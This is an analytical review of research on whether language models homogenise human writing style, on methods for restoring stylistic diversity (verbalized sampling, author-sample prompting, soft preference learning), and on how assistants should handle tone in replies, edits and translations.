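A larger gap means the newer model predicts the text better relative to the older one, which Doshi and Li treat as a sign of AI-era style. By mid-2023 the average gap had risen by 23% on Discord and 15% in the papers. It then fell from those peaks by 18% and 12% respectively, which works out to about 1% above the starting level in both cases.

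Doshi and Li suggest that writers began to avoid phrases that sounded like AI. This is plausible, but the training data of Llama 3 8B ends in March 2023. Llama would have had an advantage on text containing new names and slang from just before then, and would have lost that advantage on later text. The gap could therefore rise and fall at about the right times even if nobody's style had changed. Doshi and Li did control for topic on Discord, but new slang can appear within an old topic. If this explanation is right, the peak should come later when the analysis is repeated with a more recent model.

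The researchers also sorted the 2,100 users by how their writing had changed. They labelled 18% "Adopters", whose writing moved towards the AI-era pattern, and 21% "Resistors", whose writing didn't. Another 41% were "Pragmatists", who changed moderately and wrote more about AI, and the remaining fifth fitted no group. A "Resistor" may never have used a chatbot, so the label isn't evidence of a deliberate choice.

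Doshi and Li argue that these groups are evidence against homogenisation. But people can change in different directions and still become more alike, for instance if those with unusual styles move towards the average from opposite sides. The paper doesn't compare how much the users differed from one another before and after ChatGPT, so it can't show whether they became more alike.

### Ideas produced with and without AI

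Experiments can show more clearly what AI does to people's work, although most have looked at ideas rather than style. De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, pooled 61 effect sizes from 19 studies. Dolan (2026) explains in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* that the studies compared people working with generative AI to people working alone. Some measured how similar the results were with embeddings, and others with expert ratings.

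The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports that the AI-assisted work was more alike, with an average effect of d = 0.334. If the similarity scores follow bell curves, a random score from the AI group would be higher than one from the other group about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The effect was strongest when people solved a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport, and weaker when they listed unusual uses for an object.

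A few of the studies also gave people new tasks afterwards without AI, and their ideas still seemed more alike. This result is the most relevant to human writing itself, since it would mean AI continues to influence people after they stop using it. De Rooij and Biskjaer treat it as preliminary because so few studies tested it.

Their definition of homogenisation is a loss of diversity in meaning, so the effect size doesn't measure a loss of style. In *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues propose that AI makes writing more diverse on the surface while its ideas converge. Van Nuenen's finding that rewritten stories had a richer vocabulary fits the first half of this proposal.

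### A model of linguistic monoculture

None of this shows where the process would end if people kept using the same models for years. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, study that question mathematically. They represent a style as a set of proportions, such as how often someone writes "gonna" and how often "going to". At each step, an author's style changes by the rule

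p(next) = (1 − α) × p(now) + α × [(1 − λ) × r + λ × q]

Here p is the author's current style, r is the style the author would prefer, and q is the language model's style. The author adapts at speed α, and λ is the pressure to conform, from 0 (none) to 1 (total).

If the language model's style stays fixed, each author settles at (1 − λ) × r + λ × q. This is the straight line used earlier to measure neutralisation, with a slope of 1 − λ and an unchanged level at q. Diversity vanishes only if all authors settle at the same style, either because everyone conforms totally or because their preferences and conformity happen to produce the same result. Faster adaptation makes authors settle sooner without changing where they settle.

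Suppose Ana prefers to write "gonna" 80% of the time and Ben 20%, while the language model uses it 10% of the time. Both have λ = 0.5 and start at their preferred rates. With α = 0.2, the first step moves Ana from 80% to 73% and Ben from 20% to 19%. The table shows where they end up.

| | Ana | Ben | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred style | 80% | 20% | 60 points |
| Shared model, fixed | 45% | 15% | 30 points |
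| Shared model, retrained on their writing | 65% | 35% | 30 points |
| Personalised models | 70% | 30% | 40 points |

In the third row, developers repeatedly update the language model using equal amounts of Ana's and Ben's writing. The model's rate of "gonna" rises from 10% to 50%, the average of their preferences. This raises both authors' rates too, but the gap between them doesn't change. Recursive training shifts the shared norm, but when everyone has the same λ, it doesn't make authors more alike than a fixed model would.

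In the last row, each author has a separate model that learns half from that author's writing and half from the average of both authors. If ρ is the share that comes from the author alone, the final gap is the preferred gap multiplied by (1 − λ)/(1 − ρλ). Here that factor is 0.5/0.75, or two-thirds. If each model learned only from its own author, the full gap of 60 points would remain.

Diversity survives largely because r is fixed in the model. If Ana got used to writing "gonna" 45% of the time and came to prefer that rate, and Ben's taste changed in the same way, the process would start again from a gap of 30 points. Repeating this would eventually remove the gap, even with λ at 0.5. Whether tastes follow habits in this way is an empirical question that can't be settled with the model.

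### When conforming is sensible for each but bad for all

Thejaswi and colleagues next let authors choose λ. Each author's payoff is

−(b/2) × (distance from the model's style)² − (c/2) × (distance from the author's preferred style)² + (θ/2) × (average squared distance from other authors)

The first term is there because readers and reviewers may reward familiar, polished prose. The second is the cost of not sounding like oneself, and the third is the value of standing out. If b, c and θ are the same for everyone and b is greater than θ, the best choice for an individual is

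λ = (b − θ) / (b − θ + c)

To maximise the authors' total payoff, we would replace θ with 2θ, or set λ to 0 if b is no greater than 2θ. The extra θ appears because an author who keeps a distinctive style also helps everyone else stand out. An author deciding alone has no reason to count that benefit, so authors conform more than is best for them as a group.

For a two-author example, let b = 2 and c = θ = 1. The formulas assume that the authors' quirks are unrelated, so this time one author loves slang and the other loves semicolons. Each author's preferred style is one unit from the model's. The table gives an author's payoff, multiplied by eight to avoid fractions.

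| | Other author keeps own style | Other author conforms halfway |
|---|---|---|
| Keep own style | 0 | −3 |
| Conform halfway | 2 | −1 |

Each author scores higher by conforming halfway, whatever the other does. But if both conform, each gets −1, when each could have got 0 by keeping their own style. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When both conform, diversity, measured by squared distance, also falls to a quarter of its best level.

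The result depends on θ. If authors place no value on standing out, the best level of conformity is the same for each author as for the group, and convergence is just useful standardisation. The total also counts only authors. Including readers who benefit from standard prose would raise the best level of conformity, and including readers who enjoy variety would lower it. Nobody has yet estimated b, c, θ or λ from real writers, so the model shows how over-conformity could arise, without establishing that it has.

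### What happens when people try to sound human?

The model also leaves out writers who want to avoid the machine's style. *Machine Speech, Human Speech*, a University of Amsterdam master's thesis (Mezeklieva, 2026), reviews signs that writers are avoiding it. After researchers publicised ChatGPT's heavy use of "delve", the word became less common in arXiv abstracts, while less notorious ChatGPT words such as "significant" kept spreading.

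Mezeklieva tested how long people could keep making AI text sound more human. GPT-5.2 wrote 21 news articles of about 200 words, and each went through a chain of five editors, all native English speakers. Each person edited the previous person's version to make it sound more human. They also saw two example texts. From the second round onwards, GPT-5.2 had edited these examples to imitate the previous person's changes. A chain would stop early if two editors in a row thought they had failed to improve the text.

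No chain stopped early. Only five of the 105 editors thought they had failed, and three of those had changed nothing. The results weren't tested on readers or detectors, so the experiment shows that people could keep finding things to change but not whether the changes worked.

The texts' vocabulary became less varied. Their score on MTLD, the measure of vocabulary variety that van Nuenen also used, fell by about 10 points per round, from starting values mostly between 115 and 290. Sentence structure didn't change systematically. Errors became slightly more common, but the increase wasn't significant after correction for the number of tests.

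Mezeklieva expected that people might use rare or inventive words to mark their writing as human, and interprets the decline as simplification. Since models tend to use a more varied vocabulary in stories than people do, the editors may also have been removing variety typical of machine writing. Comparing the final versions with news articles by journalists would show whether the editing had brought variety down to an ordinary human level or below it.

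Texts can each use a less varied vocabulary without becoming more like one another. To check for a wider loss of variety, Mezeklieva joined all the articles from each round and found that the MTLD of the combined text fell too. But MTLD is calculated by going through a text in order and counting how many words pass before repetition reaches a set level. At these scores, that count is about the length of one article, so the combined figure still mostly reflects repetition within articles.

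A better sign of convergence is that the chains with the most varied vocabulary tended to lose the most variety, while those with the least varied vocabulary declined slowly or levelled off. This would bring the chains closer together, although some of this pattern could come from early scores that were high by chance. The experiment also had no group that edited the articles for another reason. Asking other people simply to improve the same articles would show whether trying to sound human narrows vocabulary more than ordinary editing does.

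## How far can the range be restored, and should it be?

People can edit the style of AI text by hand, one text at a time, as the volunteers in Mezeklieva's experiment did. Users can also change the request, and developers can change the training. Which remedy helps depends on whether the problem is the average style, its spread or its responsiveness. For instance, asking for a casual tone mainly corrects the average.

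### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues, who blame typicality bias for mode collapse, propose a remedy called verbalized sampling, which needs no training. Instead of asking for one joke about coffee, for example, the user asks for five with their probabilities. They argue that a tuned model's most likely reply to the usual request is a stereotypical joke, while its most likely reply to the new request is a set of jokes that roughly follows the frequencies it learned in its original training. Users can also get less obvious answers by asking only for those with a probability below 10%.

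The researchers tested this on models such as GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. They used 100 prompts each for poems, stories and jokes, and collected 30 answers per prompt. The answers were 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse, measured with embeddings, as when the models wrote one answer at a time. People also rated pairs of answers from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | One at a time | Plain list | Verbalized sampling |
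|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, asking for a plain list produced over 90% of the gain, probably because a model avoids repeating jokes that are already in its context. Asking for probabilities mattered more for poems and stories.

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), an outside test, found less benefit from verbalized sampling. It used simple questions with many possible answers and let models give up to 100. A plain request for all the answers reached 92% coverage with Llama 8B and 93% with GPT-4o, while the original verbalized sampling prompt reached 89% and 78% respectively.

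Verbalized sampling can restore some of the diversity lost in tuning. On poems, the base version of a 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model had a diversity score of 45.4%. With ordinary requests, the score was 20.8% after instruction tuning and 10.8% after DPO, while verbalized sampling kept it at around 30%. Some of the base model's variety may have come from poor poems, so 45.4% isn't necessarily the right goal.

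The basic method lowered writing quality, as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, especially in smaller models. Versions that had the model reason first, or answer over several turns, avoided this drop and improved quality in larger models.

We can learn little about tone from these results, because raters judged plot, style or joke structure, depending on the task. Style was probably the criterion for poems. The published stories suggest that plots change more easily than prose. Given the opening "Without a goodbye", one model wrote three stories in which a woman called Elara vanishes. With verbalized sampling, it wrote about a friend's email, a dying star and a DJ's collapse instead. But all three new stories still sound literary, with phrases like "the silent symphony of distant suns" and "the phantom limb of a friendship".

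Zhang and colleagues' dialogue experiment shows the difference between spread and shift more clearly. Models played people whom a persuader was asking to donate to a children's charity. With verbalized sampling, the size of the models' donations and the variety of their wording came closer to those of real participants, but the models still used more complex language.

Other new methods also target content. In *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, Xu and Zhang (2026) had models think in several languages and pooled the answers, which covered more cultural knowledge and values. *PRISM* (2026) describes a way to make a model produce varied output on demand, which helps with training on mathematics and code.

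The simplest way to apply these ideas to a single email is to ask the model for a blunt, a neutral and a warm version. The model provides the range of tones, and the user reads all three versions and picks the one that suits the situation. This doesn't work for a translation into a language the user can't read.

### Samples of the user's own writing

Samples of a writer's work could restore a model's responsiveness to that writer. Wang and colleagues supplied five samples per author, which helped only partly. They also tried choosing samples about as long as the new text. For Reddit posts, this evidently made the imitations sound more human but less like their own authors. The share that GPTZero classed as human rose from 11% to 52%, while the share that were closer to their own author's profile than to other people's fell from 72% to 57%.

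Newer models haven't solved the problem. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) tested how well six models could imitate the Amazon reviews of 100 people. They scored the imitations with an embedding model that places texts by the same author close together. Two reviews by one person were 0.197 apart on average, and reviews by different people were 0.371 apart. An imitation counted as successful if it was within 0.265 of the author's real reviews.

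| Model | Success, simple prompt | Success, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 29% | 36% |
| Claude Opus | 2% | 3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 3% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 | 0% | 0% |

The detailed prompt, which explained which features of style to imitate, made little difference. The researchers had picked reviewers with an unusually consistent style, which should have made the task easier. For five of the six models, imitations were closer when a person's own reviews were more alike. Whether the person's style was distinctive made no reliable difference.

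Gemini's lead came largely from copying. Its reviews contained around 700 sentences that exactly matched the samples, compared with 58 matches among the authors' own reviews. It also adapted sentences, turning "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part" into "Convincing the developers to implement it is the hard part". Copying is a problem for the user as well as for the test, because text copied from an old email can include outdated facts. Llama made a similar mistake when it copied details from RASTA's examples into its translations.

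A ban on copying also has a drawback, because people repeat themselves. A model that avoids every phrase in a writer's samples will also avoid the writer's favourite expressions. Gupta and Ishihara scored the overlap between two sentences by dividing the number of three-word sequences they share by the number of different sequences across the two, then averaged each author's highest score. People's overlap with their own other reviews was 0.330. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 0.294 with the simple prompt and 0.095 with the detailed one, which warned against copying. It might be better to tell the model to reuse habits of phrasing but no facts or whole sentences, though nobody seems to have tested this.

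### Training on varied human text

Prompts have to work against whatever tone the model learned, whereas further training can change it. The fine-tuning by Skobelev and colleagues, for example, brought models' variety closer to people's, as measured by how often two answers match. Suppose 50% of a forum's replies are blunt, 30% neutral and 20% warm. Two random replies then have the same tone with probability

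0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38

If a model's shares are 80%, 15% and 5%, the probability is 0.665, or 1.75 times the human figure, which is mode collapse. But a model with 20% blunt, 30% neutral and 50% warm replies matches the human figure of 0.38 exactly. Its replies are as varied as the human ones, but their average tone is wrong, so a perfect result on this measure doesn't show that a model has learned a community's style.

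The researchers prove that the gap between the two matching probabilities can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's. A model that imitates people closely enough must therefore roughly match their variety. With a divergence of 0.01, the model's matching probability in the forum example would have to be between 0.28 and 0.48.

Training on a small dataset can narrow the range further. If people are evenly split between two answers, a model trained on a small sample might end up at 70:30 or 30:70, depending on who is in the sample. Across many such models, the average is still 50:50. But two answers from the same model match with probability 0.58 instead of 0.5, so each model is less varied than the population.

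Skobelev and colleagues saw a loss of this kind in Qwen3.5-2B, the model that started with the most human-like variety on opinion surveys. Early in its fine-tuning on an American survey, its answers matched each other 2.22 times as often as people's did. But with more than about 3,000 examples, all four models came within 10% of the human figure on all three surveys. These figures are medians over thousands of combinations of question and demographic group, so some groups could still be far off.

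Both Qwen models started out more varied than people on programming problems, so always pushing for more diversity would have moved them further from the human level.

If the same held for style, a forum with thousands of posts could provide enough text to train a model with a realistic range of tones. A single person rarely has enough text, as Wang and colleagues point out, and a separate model for every user would be expensive. Survey answers are also much simpler than prose, so 3,000 examples may be far too few. Song mentions Spectrum Tuning, a method aimed more directly at style, which trains a model on diverse valid outputs to control stylistic variation.

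### Changing preference tuning

Slocum and colleagues want to keep preference tuning but stop it from turning a small majority into near-unanimity. Their method, soft preference learning, splits the KL penalty in two. Training maximises

average reward + α × (entropy of the model) − β × (cross-entropy with the reference model)

The entropy term rewards variety, and the cross-entropy is higher when the model gives answers that are unlikely under the reference model. Ordinary RLHF and DPO set α equal to β. With separate settings, a developer can reward variety more strongly without changing β.

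If 60% of raters prefer answer A and the reference model is evenly split, the best new model gives A odds of (0.6/0.4)^(1/α).

| α | Share of answer A |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98% |
| 0.2 | 88% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 1 | 60% |

With β at 0.1, moving from the first row to the last makes the best model match the raters, but it also weakens the pull of the reference model. The ratio α/β acts like a temperature for whole answers. At a ratio of 10, an answer that ordinary DPO would make a million times less likely than another becomes only about four times less likely. This helps terrible answers as much as good but unusual ones.

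Ordinary temperature has a different weakness, because it acts on each token separately and the errors add up. If a higher temperature increases the chance of a nonsensical token from 0.1% to 1%, the chance that a 200-token answer contains at least one rises from 18% to 87%.

In tests with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, soft preference learning gave a better trade-off between diversity and quality than DPO with a higher temperature on all nine combinations of three diversity measures and three quality measures. On six of the nine, it also beat three sampling methods that were more careful than raising the temperature. Quality still fell as diversity rose, but the output never became mostly nonsense, even at a ratio of 11.

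On hard school maths problems with 128 attempts each, the method outperformed ordinary DPO by 10%, because trying different approaches helps. On easy and medium problems, ordinary DPO did best. A developer might therefore want more variety for fiction than for a question with one right answer.

None of the diversity measures assessed tone. In the sample stories about a doctor and a relative, DPO produced two doctors named Amelia, and the new method produced an Alanna and an Emma. The prose stayed sentimental, with "golden rays" of sun and a doctor who "felt her heart tremble". As with verbalized sampling, names and events seem to change more easily than style.

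### Rewarding uncertainty from the start

Mahapatra trained four 410-million-parameter models from scratch with different rewards for entropy, then measured stylistic features directly. The training minimised the prediction error minus λ times the entropy, so a larger λ means a stronger reward. The feature ratio again compares the models' text with human text, and a ratio of 1 means they match. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and a perplexity of 48 is like choosing among 48 equally likely tokens.

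| λ | Average feature ratio | Perplexity | Distinct four-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 48.4 | 28% |
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 53.6 | 41% |
| 1 | 2.16 | 239.3 | 70% |
| 5 | 0.78 | 786.5 | 80% |

The weakest reward looks far better than λ = 5, since its feature ratio is nearest to 1 and its perplexity is only about 11% higher than without the reward. Mahapatra considers λ = 5 the best setting because its text was the most diverse, and argues that the sixteenfold rise in perplexity reflects this diversity. But randomly chosen words would also form many distinct sequences, and the rise more likely means that the model had become much worse at predicting language.

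Even that result is tentative. An average of 0.96 could come from some features being far too common and others almost absent. The ratio also rises and then falls as λ increases, but this could be chance, because there was only one model at each setting. Repeating the experiment with several models at settings around 0.1 and having people rate the text would be useful.

### What products offer

Commercial assistants mostly let users adjust the average style of their writing. Wang and colleagues noted in 2025 that Anthropic's Claude let users adjust tone, voice and formality, but argued that a few sliders can't capture a personal style. A "casual" setting also applies to everything, so the user has to change it before writing a formal letter to the bank.

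OpenAI describes the behaviour it wants in a public document called the Model Spec. The default style in an earlier version was "warm, empathetic, and helpful", with guidance on how to adapt it, according to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, including faithfulness to human intent (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI also retired much of the detailed guidance on style, and Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that most of the style rules are gone.

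In principle, the revision favours responding to what people want. A new subsection explains how a model should work that out from conversations, memories and other context. Someone who asks for a translation of an angry letter presumably wants the translation to sound angry too. But OpenAI also wants models to follow relevant social and professional norms, and a model could take that as a reason to soften the translation.

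It is too early to expect a measurable change. OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully reflect the updated Model Spec, according to *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that cites Reuters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. Deleting a style rule also doesn't remove habits a model has already learned. Running the same translation and editing tests before and after the next round of training would show whether the new principles affect tone.

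### When the assistant speaks for itself

The full human range is a poor target for an assistant's own replies. People answering a stranger's question about a medicine range from kind to contemptuous, and nobody benefits if one in twenty of an assistant's replies is contemptuous. It seems right for its replies to be courteous on average and to vary fairly little in tone. They should still suit the situation, since a cheerful list of bullet points is a bad answer to someone whose father has just died.

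Intimacy needs more restraint than informality does. "I've missed you" implies a relationship, and a model that writes it to an affectionate user may mislead a lonely person or encourage dependence. The style experiments didn't measure how common such harm is. But a model can be warm without claiming closeness, for example by writing "I'm so sorry, that sounds like an awful week."

Similarly, a reply to a user who writes in a dialect such as Nigerian English can be respectful without imitating it, and imitation can become caricature. The case for restraint is weaker when users ask for replies in their own variety, because they have chosen it and can tell when the model gets it wrong.

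### When the words are the user's own

Fidelity matters most in translation. Suppose a landlord writes, "Get out by Friday or your stuff goes in the street", and the tenant receives this translated as "Please vacate by Friday, or we may have to remove your belongings". The deadline is the same, but the threat is much less obvious. A tenant who doesn't know the landlord's language can't detect the change, whereas someone who asks for an edit can compare the two versions and reject the new one.

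A faithful translator can also help people abuse each other, so it is reasonable to argue for limits. Softening messages without saying so is a bad way to set them, because the sender and the recipient end up with different ideas of what was said. If a developer doesn't want its product to translate a sender's abuse, the product can refuse or state that it has toned the message down. A recipient who wants to know what an abusive message says has a strong case for getting a translation that keeps the rudeness. Where the tone is unclear, or the grammar requires a choice such as "tu" or "vous", the model can ask or give both options.

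How much a model should change when editing depends on the request. "Fix the grammar" gives it no reason to remove slang, while "make this suitable for my professor" does. "Improve this" could mean either. A sensible default would be to correct errors, leave the tone alone and list any changes of tone as suggestions. People writing in a second language could still ask for standard professional prose, and many would.

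Writing new text in a user's voice is harder to judge, because a program can't easily tell whether the writing samples belong to the user. Gupta and Ishihara warn that a fraudster could imitate a manager or a relative. They mention two British criminal cases, from before language models, in which perpetrators imitated their victims' style in text messages to mislead investigators. Simple prompts had reassuringly low success rates in their own test, but determined attackers may do better. Gupta and Ishihara cite research in which more strategic methods fooled authorship-checking software in up to 78% of impersonation attempts.

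The same research reports success rates of up to 92% for disguising an author. Disguise can help criminals, but it can also protect an employee reporting misconduct, who may want a model to remove every trace of personal style. Ordinary rewriting doesn't do this reliably, because the classifiers that Sourati and colleagues tested could still guess some of the writers' traits afterwards. An employee who needs anonymity would be safer with a tool designed and tested for it than with an assistant that makes people sound more alike as a side effect.
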